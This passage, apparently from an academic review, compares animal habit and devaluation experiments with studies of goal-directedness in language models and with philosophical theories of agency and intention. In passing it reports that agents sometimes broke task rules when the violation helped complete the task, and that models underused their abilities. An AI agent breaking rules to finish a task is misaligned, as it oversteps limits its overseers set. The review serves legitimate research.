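Liljeholm connects these quantities to the standard theory of action. The reward corresponds to the agent's desire, and ΔP to its belief that the action is a means to what it desires. Devaluation therefore changes the desire and leaves the belief unchanged, while degradation does the opposite. But an animal needs both to pass either test. For example, a rat that never learned which food the lever delivers has no reason to stop pressing when that food loses its value.

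### When pressing becomes a habit

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then made each rat averse to one of the two foods by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than those averse to the other food. Illness alone could not explain this difference, because both groups had been ill.

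Adams reported a limit to this result in 1982. He compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. Spoiling the food so that the rats no longer wanted it reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many later studies replicated this effect of overtraining.

Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of practice, and conspicuous cues may speed up its loss. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports an experiment with 13 rats in which each trial began when the lever, a conspicuous cue, slid into the cage. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one training session but rapidly lost this sensitivity with further training.

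Habits are a problem for Wright's analysis of goals. An overtrained rat presses a lever because pressing has brought food, so the analysis implies that it presses for the sake of food, even if it would refuse to eat the food. Skinner's view of purpose has the same problem, because rewards can shape an action that no longer depends on how much the animal wants the reward.

### Habits in people

Researchers have struggled to produce the same change in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press buttons for snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the volunteers trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* calls this result promising, but lists several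 later attempts that did not replicate it.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to induce habits in people and failed each time. Molinero and colleagues found that a different test, contingency degradation, also fails to detect habits in people.

The free-operant study had more success with a game that people played on their phones in everyday life. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed, even though they got the most practice and the most rewards. Repetition alone therefore seems to be a poor predictor of habit in people, although it works fairly well for laboratory rats.

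### Why an action might continue

If an action continues after devaluation, it did not depend on the outcome's current value in that test. The action is not necessarily a habit, because the devaluation may not have worked. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes a check for this. Rats kept pressing the lever after their food had been paired with illness, but they visited the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good. They evidently no longer wanted the food, so failed devaluation does not explain why they kept pressing.

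People may also keep responding for a worthless outcome because they don't know which response earns it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment by Claire Gillan and colleagues on patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned to give the rewarded responses as well as healthy volunteers did, but after hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, they kept responding for those outcomes more often than the volunteers did. Gillan and colleagues inferred that the patients' goal-directed control was weak and that they relied too much on habit. But the patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they may have kept responding out of ignorance rather than habit.

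Experimenters can check for this by asking people what they know. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* used twelve two-minute blocks in which participants could press a space bar for 25p rewards. The effect of pressing varied from block to block, and after each one the participants judged how far pressing had caused the rewards. The patients' pressing did not match their judgements, so knowing what an action does is not always enough to control it. Anyone who is distracted may likewise press for a reward they know is worthless.

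An animal may also press a lever for another goal, such as keeping busy. Giving it two levers that deliver different foods helps to rule this out. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats ate their fill of one food and then had access to both levers for five minutes, with no food delivered. They pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. A rat that only wanted something to do would have had no reason to prefer the other lever.

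### Whether language models use what they can do

Researchers who study language models face the same problem of telling a lack of interest from a lack of ability. Tom Everitt and colleagues designed their score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* to separate the two, and they calculate it as follows:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

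Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, where random pairs average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. Its score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Nobody can observe the 17 cm directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately and then simulating how the model would do if it always performed as well as it did in those tests.

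Their blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading contains random error. One task is to build the tallest two-block tower. Another gives the heights and asks for two towers as equal as possible, which requires reasoning but no measuring. A third also requires the model to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and unrelated Wikipedia passages interrupt it equally often. The last task combines all of these demands.

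In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but both seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

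Low scores did not simply reflect weak abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it got a lower score. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its full abilities.

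Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. Models that seem to be slacking could therefore be pursuing a goal that is not in the prompt. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In its experiments, 20 models had to choose between tasks and then perform them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative.

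Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that taking capability into account could also deal with objects like a stone that "wants" cheese but cannot move. However, the formula leaves the stone's score undefined rather than low. The stone's best performance is no better than its random performance, so the score is zero divided by zero.

### Changing what success brings

Everitt and colleagues varied the task and the encouragement, but not the consequences of building a good tower. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, made a change closer to devaluation. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted an average of 94% of the models' other choices.

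They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The models wrote each piece twice, from prompts that differed only in whether the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the two versions without knowing which was which.

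| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Across all 28 combinations of model and task, the models did not reliably write better for outcomes they had ranked highly. An appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of those combinations, so the models had not already been doing their best. They failed this devaluation test, but that is not evidence of habit, because they had not practised anything for a reward. They may have doubted that the sponsor existed, or may just have been trying to do what the user asked.

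The models wrote worse when success would fund harmful causes, which suggests that they did not ignore consequences altogether. But developers had probably trained models to avoid the causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the models may have been reacting to the harmful wording and would have written worse whatever the writing led to. An experimenter could test this by keeping the wording and making it clear that the quality of the entry would not affect the funding.

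A model's answers about what it wants may also be unreliable. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the small model Mistral 7B was offered money, its rating of its own motivation rose from 81 to 85, but its performance fell from 5.11 to 5.01. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers about their preferences with their choices in games. In the final round, with nothing left to plan for, every model earned more for itself than its answers predicted. Zhou and Ackerman may therefore have offered outcomes that the models rank highly when asked but do not pursue.

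Models do not always switch goals when a better option is available. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026) describes an experiment in which people and models could abandon their current goal for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and once in each of those 10. On average, GPT-5 stuck with its goals more than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less.

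### Changing what actions do

Models respond more clearly when the rules of a task change what an action achieves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through small mazes. The model picked up a key in every run when a locked door blocked the route, but in 17% of runs when they removed the door, which made the key useless.

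Most of the model's behaviour therefore depended on what the key was for, but some attraction to the key remained. In the mazes without a door, three quarters of the model's wrong moves took it towards the key. In other mazes, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The model may have learned to associate keys with progress from its training text. Practice in the maze is an unlikely cause, because the model could see the whole grid and the prompt explained what the key did.

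*Instrumental Choices* (2026) found something similar when agents could break a rule to complete a task. They rarely did, but making the violation more useful had more effect than raising the stakes. In psychologists' terms, the agents responded more to what the action would achieve than to how much the result mattered.

Models seem much worse at learning what works from a record of rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (October 2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave models their earlier attempts at a task with the score for each. Seeing these attempts usually helps, and researchers often describe this as a form of reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues kept the attempts but swapped high scores for low, replaced the scores with random numbers or deleted them. The open model Qwen-3.5-9B still improved almost as much as with the original scores, and even with reversed scores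 it did much better than with no record.

They then gave six small and mid-range models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, five fixed attempts at each of 60 programming problems. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 213 showed no improvement. Another 133 improved, but no more with true scores than with false ones. Only 14 improved most with true scores. This count probably understates the effect of the scores, because a problem that a model solved equally well in every condition counted as no effect.

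Repetition had a larger influence. Without any record, 16% of Qwen's programs happened to match one of the set-aside attempts. When Qwen was shown those attempts without their scores, 34% matched. Being shown its worst attempt raised the rate at which it produced that attempt again from 0.7% to 3.1%. Adding the true scores lowered that rate to 2.5% and raised the rate for the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0%, so the scores did have some effect.

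This looks somewhat like a habit, and one theory attributes human habits to the strengthening of recently repeated actions. But ignoring the scores could also be sensible, because the task was to write a correct program, and a model that can evaluate the code directly has little reason to rely on the scores. A better test would use a task in which only the scores show which action works.

### A rival explanation from text

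Results from language models are harder to interpret than results from rats, because the models were trained on text about experiments like these. A model told that its reward is worthless may stop pursuing it because people in its training text do. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that gave machines psychiatric labels or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of models trained on text had used a test to rule out this kind of explanation.

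They propose a devaluation experiment that would be much more like the one with rats. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly, and an identical copy at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then set one reward to zero in a separate phase and test both copies without feedback. A third copy would only read a description of the training. If that copy behaved the same way, the result could have come from the description alone.

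Schulz and Scheuber also suggest looking inside the agent. If its habits depended on a separate pathway from cue to response, switching off that pathway should make the agent sensitive to the reward's value again. If the agent had instead never learned which response earned which reward, switching off the pathway should not restore that sensitivity. Researchers may not be able to find two separate pathways in a language model.

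In an earlier experiment, they instead varied the link between action and reward. In each of sixteen pairs, two identical copies of a small language model performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. They did not test a copy that had only read about the training, so they treat the result as provisional.

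### How the tests compare with the definitions

Devaluation tests whether an animal adapts before it experiences what its action now brings. A habitual animal adapts only afterwards. The definition from Kenton and colleagues does not separate these two ways of adapting, because their experimenters move the cheese and then wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. An overtrained, habitual rat could pass such a test. In the amphetamine study, rats that had ignored the devaluation pressed less once pressing delivered the unpleasant food again. MEG would also fail to distinguish a habitual rat from a goal-directed one while the food was still good, since both would be pressing for it.

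The tests also make it easier to tell whether an animal has had a fair chance to learn of a change. Before returning a rat to the lever, the experimenter can check that the rat now avoids the food, instead of inferring from its lever pressing what it knows about the food's value. This is harder with a language model, because avoiding an outcome in one conversation may be weak evidence of what the model will do in another.

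Psychologists, however, have to choose which outcome to devalue before they start. If a rat pressed the lever because it liked the click, spoiling the food would have no effect, and they might mistake its pressing for a habit. The algorithms from Kenton and colleagues check every variable in the model, so they could identify the click as the rat's goal if the model included it. They can also show whether food is an end or a means, which devaluation alone does not. A rat that stops pressing for spoiled food could have wanted the food for its taste or only to relieve its hunger.

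Liljeholm describes a kind of control that an action's value and ΔP can miss. Suppose one lever always gives food and the other always gives water, and a rat is equally hungry and thirsty. Both levers have the same value, so MEG is zero for the rat's current utility function. But if the rat becomes thirstier, it can switch to the water lever. Switching wouldn't help if both levers gave the same mixture of food and water. Liljeholm measures this control with "instrumental divergence", which compares the outcome probabilities under each action, regardless of the outcomes' value. It is log 2, or 0.69, for the two different levers and zero for two identical ones. Norton and Liljeholm found that people choosing between gambling rooms seemed to value this control in itself. A model that counted it as a reward predicted their choices better than models that counted only money.

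## Whether agency lies in the system, its origin or its description

A rat that becomes thirsty can switch to the water lever by itself. Other systems change their behaviour only when someone rebuilds or retrains them. Theorists disagree about whether such systems are agents, and about how much the answer depends on how an investigator describes them.

### The thermostat and its designers

If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the temperature is below 20°C. The room will get colder, so the thermostat will never switch the heater off. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt when its actions have different effects. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and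 colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze a program's policy after training, and the program then follows it even if its actions start to have different effects. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but not the frozen policy, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They admit that having to consider the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact about simple agents, that they often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

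A thermostat runs a weak heater for longer than a strong one. If a room needs an average of 1 kilowatt to stay at 20°C, the thermostat will run a 2-kilowatt heater half the time and a 4-kilowatt heater a quarter of the time. If we call this share of time its policy, the policy depends on what the heater does to the room, so the thermostat may seem to adapt. But the formal definition requires an agent's policy to stop responding to an outcome that the agent can no longer affect. The thermostat doesn't meet this requirement, because if someone disconnects the heater, it still keeps the switch on all day in a room at 15°C and off all day in a room at 25°C.

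Once we consider how a system was created, it is less clear which goal to ascribe to it. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. The program would probably have learned to go elsewhere if the coin had been elsewhere during training, so the program and its training together seem directed at the coin. After training ends, the program alone seems directed at the end of the level. The training explains why the program behaves as it does, but an investigator who wants to predict its behavior should test the trained program itself.

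### Historical theories and Swampman

Some philosophers hold that a thing's purposes depend on its history. Ruth Millikan developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a thing's "proper function" is roughly whatever its ancestors did that explains why things of that type were reproduced. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. It keeps this function even if it is too diseased to pump. Millikan explained the content of beliefs and desires in a similar way.

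Both Millikan and Kenton and colleagues look beyond the present system. Millikan asks what actually happened to the system's ancestors, and ascribes the function to the heart itself. Kenton and colleagues ask what the system's makers would have done if its effects had been different, and ascribe agency to the thermostat and its makers together.

A duplicate with no history is a difficult case for historical theories. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson argued that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them. He also argued that it had no thoughts. Millikan had already accepted that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions.

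The counterfactual definition, by contrast, counts Swampman as an agent from the moment he appears, because he adapts to the effects of his actions. If he learns that the lift is broken, he takes the stairs, as Davidson would have done. Many people will find the claim that he is an agent more plausible than the claim that he has no intentions.

But the same problem returns for simpler systems. Suppose the lightning also produces a thermostat. It would not adapt if its heater were reversed, and it has no designer who would have built it differently for such a heater. An identical thermostat from a factory is part of a larger system that is an agent, unlike the one made by lightning. Random numbers that happened to match a trained program's weights would differ from the trained program in the same way. Kenton and colleagues can therefore make agency independent of history for people, but not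 for thermostats and frozen policies.

Millikan replied that she was explaining what functions and beliefs are in the actual world, much as chemists discovered what water is, and not analysing what we would say about imaginary cases. No behavioural test could settle the dispute, because Swampman is stipulated to behave as Davidson would. Evidence could still show whether history explains something that present dispositions do not. The best candidate for this is malfunction, since it is hard to say what is wrong with a diseased heart without mentioning what hearts are for.

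### When history counts against agency

A system's history can also be a reason to deny that it is an agent. Desmond (2023) argues in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* that natural selection and agency are rival explanations of behaviour. If selection has "pre-decided" how an organism will respond to each type of stimulus, then selection is the real cause of what the organism does. Likewise, a robot lawnmower does not cause its own behaviour, because its designers decided in advance what it would do.

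Flexible behaviour alone does not exempt an organism from this argument, because selection can favour a whole rule that links many types of environment to many responses. Desmond compares such an organism to a judge who reduces a sentence by 25% when three criteria are met and by 30% when four are met. The judge only calculates the reduction, because whoever wrote the rules has already done the deliberating.

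On Desmond's view, agency arises when an organism's inherited goals do not settle what it should do. When a lion approaches a feeding gazelle, hunger inclines the gazelle to stay and fear inclines it to run, and for a moment neither prevails. The gazelle may move a short distance to see whether the lion follows before choosing. Desmond calls this symmetry breaking, a physics term for a process in which one of several equally likely outcomes occurs.

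A rock balanced on a precipice also breaks a symmetry when it tips to one side, and Desmond recognises this as the leading counterexample to his account. Unlike the rock, the gazelle looks for information that bears on the choice. A critic could answer that looking for information is an inherited rule too. Desmond's standard may also exclude too much. A mouse that compares two routes by a fixed method and takes the better one would not be an agent, however well it adapted.

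Selection could not have shaped a specific response to a situation that an organism's ancestors never met. Desmond points out that defenders of goal-based accounts could therefore use unfamiliar environments to separate an organism's own agency from the effects of selection. They would first have to explain what counts as a new environment, because an apparently new situation may consist of old cues in a new arrangement.

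### Adapting within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, yet the model may change what it does when a user tells it that a tool now works differently. Its policy hasn't changed if "policy" means the rule that links the whole conversation to the next action, but it has changed if "policy" means the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation. Before the message, the model would have used the tool, and now it avoids it.

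Kenton and colleagues count their slot-machine program as adapting, although its code can stay the same while its record of past payouts grows. This supports calling the second rule the policy. By the same reasoning, a fixed network that used earlier results to choose later actions would be an agent for the length of the conversation. This doesn't contradict what they say about frozen policies, which is only that they are not agents "in general".

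The maze and reward experiments in the previous section gave mixed results on whether existing models adapt enough. Researchers could test this better by giving a model two unfamiliar tools, only one of which works, and swapping their effects halfway through without telling it. If the model switched tools, they could then disconnect both and keep varying the outcome. A model that was using the tools for their effects should stop adjusting its choice to the outcome, while one that repeated whatever it had done before a success might not.

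Desmond could object that training determined the model's response in advance. But training cannot have included every conversation the model will have, so any success with a truly new rule must come from a more general ability to learn. Evolution gave animals such an ability too. If providing that ability were enough to make selection the real agent, very few animals would be agents in their own right.

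### What an adaptable system must know

A system that adapts as soon as it is told about a change, without trial and error, must already have information about how its environment works. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a precise version of this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They showed that if an agent's regret, or shortfall from the best it could have done, stays low under a wide enough range of changes, an investigator can work out an approximate causal model of its environment from its policies.

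The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose there is no ice, and cheese lies to the right of a mouse with probability q. The investigator knows that the mouse wants the cheese, but does not know q. She tells the mouse that someone will put the cheese on the left with probability r and will otherwise leave it where it is. (We have to imagine a mouse that understands this.) The chance that the cheese is on the right is now (1 − r)q. She then raises r until the mouse switches from right to left, which an ideal mouse does when the two sides are equally good:

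(1 − r)q = 1/2, so q = 1 / (2(1 − r))

If the mouse switches at r = 0.444, q is 0.9. The estimate is less exact if the mouse has some regret. If its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, and its regret is never more than 0.1, it might switch anywhere between r = 0.39 and r = 0.5, so the investigator's estimate of q could be anything from 0.82 to 1. If its regret is never more than 0.01, the estimate will be between 0.89 and 0.91.

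Similar experiments can reveal which variables cause which. Suppose a lamp usually lights up on the side where the cheese is. A mouse that follows the lamp does well until someone starts switching the lamp by hand. To keep its regret low in both situations, the mouse must follow the lamp when it works normally and ignore it when someone is switching it. These choices show that the lamp indicates the cheese's location but does not cause it.

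The theorem depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent knows which change someone has made.
2. The possible changes include interventions on every relevant variable and random mixtures of those interventions.
3. No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
4. The agent's decision does not alter any other variable that affects its utility.

The last assumption excludes the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position and thereby whether it gets the cheese. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, because in rare cases the probabilities balance exactly and hide a causal link.

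*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, David Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the world. It considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, rather than one that can cope with many changes to the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. The probabilities of each action's effects never change. The agent must achieve goals with up to n stages nearly as often as the best possible policy would.

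In the proof, the agent chooses between two ways of succeeding. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a step to the right on the ice works. She asks the agent to try the step 20 times and to succeed either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first action must show which of these it is aiming for. If each step works with probability 0.75, the chance of at most 14 successes is 38% and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. A capable agent will therefore aim for "more than k" when k is 14 and "at most k" when k is 15. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the probability is about 15/20. The error in the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts, so longer goals give better estimates. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

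Both theorems treat the agent as a fixed rule that produces suitable behaviour for each announced change or goal, so they can apply to a policy whose weights are frozen. They do not apply to a system that adapts only through retraining, because the new environment can supply the missing information during retraining. In the thermostat example, the designers are the ones who know what heaters do.

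The theorems show that an investigator could derive a world model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one. In principle, a huge list giving the best action for every case would also "contain" a world model in this sense. The theorems also assume competence over a far wider range of cases than anyone could test. To show that a real system uses a world model, researchers would have to find the model inside it, alter it, and check that the system's behaviour changed to match.

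Goals can be difficult to find inside a network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, since many different sets of weights can perform the same task. The experiment seems weak evidence for this. Anyone could probably identify a network's task by running it on examples of both, so the weights do carry the information, even if these classifiers could not extract it.

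### One thermometer, three models

Whatever is inside a system, an investigator has to choose which variables to include in a model of it, and the method of Kenton and colleagues classifies the variables differently depending on that choice. They illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer gets made, which determines whether its readings are correct.

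| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

These results are consistent. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is how the factory turns blueprints into thermometers. When the model leaves out the blueprint, the mechanism covers everything that determines which thermometer gets made, including the designer's choice. If people started using a different temperature scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint and the factory would make a different thermometer. The second model represents this correctly, but in less detail.

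MacDermott and colleagues object that the method also depends on how the modeller labels the variables. A modeller can draw their example of the mouse and the cheese with or without mechanism variables. They consider the two versions essentially the same causal model, yet the algorithm from Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They suggest thinking of a mechanism as something that stays in place over many trials. This gives the labels a physical meaning, but someone still has to decide what counts as one trial. A language model can adapt between trials if each message is a trial, but not if each conversation is a trial and the model keeps nothing from earlier ones. MacDermott and colleagues therefore seem right that the causal structure alone does not determine the labels. But once an investigator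 has defined a trial, only an experiment can show whether the system adapts.

### Utility functions that fit anything

The choice of utility function raises a similar difficulty. Any policy maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, so even Dennett's lectern counts as a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by considering only utility functions over variables other than the system's own actions, and they note that an investigator could instead penalise complicated utility functions. Interventions provide a third way, since they can show that a system like the clockwork toy turns right whatever the consequences.

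These methods exclude trivial goals but sometimes leave more than one. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If an experimenter offered it yellow wax and it ran to the wax, that would suggest that yellowness guides its search, but would not settle whether its goal is cheese or yellow things. Someone who explains goals by their history could say that the mouse wants cheese and has made a mistake, because it learned to chase yellow things by finding cheese.

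### Agents that set their own boundaries and norms

Some theorists deny that an observer's choices could help determine whether something is an agent. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that an agent must define its own boundary, be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues use "individuality" for the condition that an agent must have its own boundary. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them together. A living cell continually rebuilds itself and its membrane, and so separates itself from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary cannot depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent, whose own boundary would then depend on another observer, and so on without end.

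It is harder to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. Supplying the energy is not necessary, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence may not help either, because a person who dives off a cliff follows much the same path as one who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require that the system sometimes change the terms on which it interacts with its environment. They express this with three equations:

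dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The third describes how the system changes some of those conditions, p, during a limited period T. For example, a diver standing on a cliff interacts with solid ground until she jumps, which changes the conditions so that gravity determines her motion. Nothing in the environment makes this change for her.

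An agent must also be able to fail by its own standards. A bacterium can fail to reach the food it needs, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the bacterium's standards come from its need to keep rebuilding itself to survive, which makes some circumstances good for it and others bad, whatever anyone else thinks. They apply their three conditions for agency to five cases.

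| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on the person with a tremor concerns only the tremor. The same person is an agent when she reaches for a cup.

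Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its interaction with its environment and so helps to sustain itself. Swampman qualifies from the start because his body maintains itself. A thermostat does not, because people decide what counts as part of it and what temperature it should keep. A language model probably fails for the same reason, however well it adapts in conversation. Their definition does not limit agency to living things, so an artificial system that maintained itself could be an agent.

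This definition requires different evidence from the one that Kenton and colleagues propose. Besides testing behaviour, an investigator has to find out whether the system's internal processes produce and maintain the system. The definition may also be too narrow. A heat-seeking missile adjusts skilfully to its target's movements but is destroyed when it succeeds. Knowing that the missile does not sustain itself is of little use in predicting whether it will turn when its target turns.

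### Whether relative means arbitrary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues add adaptation to the conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that an investigator can assess each condition only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. Someone has to choose where the system ends, which variables could count as the source of an action and, to avoid trivial goals, which goals to take seriously. Adaptation needs a frame too, because we can describe any system, such as the language model in conversation, as following one fixed rule that links its entire past to its next output.

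The argument about an endless series of observers does not clearly defeat this view, because a frame can be just a list of variables and their possible values, rather than a person. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the bacterium's membrane makes some boundaries better than others. Abel and colleagues could accept this and ask what makes a boundary better, and the answer may itself involve a choice about what to explain.

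An answer can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and may be moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, regardless of anyone's preference. Similarly, once an investigator has chosen the variables and defined a trial, experiments determine whether the system adapts.

The comparison is limited because physicists know exactly how to convert a speed from one frame to another, while no one has a general rule of this kind for agency. The thermometer example suggests part of such a rule, since its models disagree only because each leaves out different variables. Kenton and colleagues hope to study how game graphs change when a modeller removes variables.

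Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion from the role of description, arguing that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. But this fit is also a fact about the system, and most models of a given system will fit it badly. Rajcic and Søgaard do not consider such measures misguided, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call "objective".

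Some descriptions are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include only variables they know how to measure and change. The values of each variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. A model with separate variables for "the mouse goes left" and "the mouse goes right" breaks the last rule, because the mouse cannot do both.

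Investigators could test how much the remaining choices matter by modelling the same system in several ways that all follow this advice. If two models predicted different results for the same experiment, running it would show that at least one was wrong. If they made the same predictions but identified different parts of the system as the agent, experiments could not decide between them, and the choice would depend on the model's purpose. For example, an engineer repairing a thermostat can use a model that omits its designer, but someone investigating why it was badly designed needs a model that includes the designer.

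## Intended outcomes and side effects

Almost every action has results the agent did not act to bring about. If Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, he has caused both the payout and the loss of the car. Even if he knew the fire would destroy the car, most people would say he intended only to get the money. A theory of intention has to explain this difference.

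Under the counterfactual approach, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Bob intended to get the insurance money, because he would not have started the fire if the insurer had been going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still have started the fire if a falling tree had been about to crush the car.

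The test counts both means and ends as intended, whereas the terminal arrows in Kenton and colleagues' method identify only ends. If Bob bought petrol for the fire, he intended to get petrol, because he would not have gone to the shop if he had already had some.

### Beliefs, utilities and alternatives

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, developed this test into a full definition. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which lets them calculate what it would have done in other circumstances. The definition needs three things:

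1. The agent's probabilities. These cover both how the world works, meaning which structural causal model is correct, and the values of the exogenous variables.
2. The agent's utility function, which ranks worlds. A world is a complete list of values for the endogenous variables.
3. The actions available to the agent, and a "reference set" of alternatives with which to compare the action it performed.

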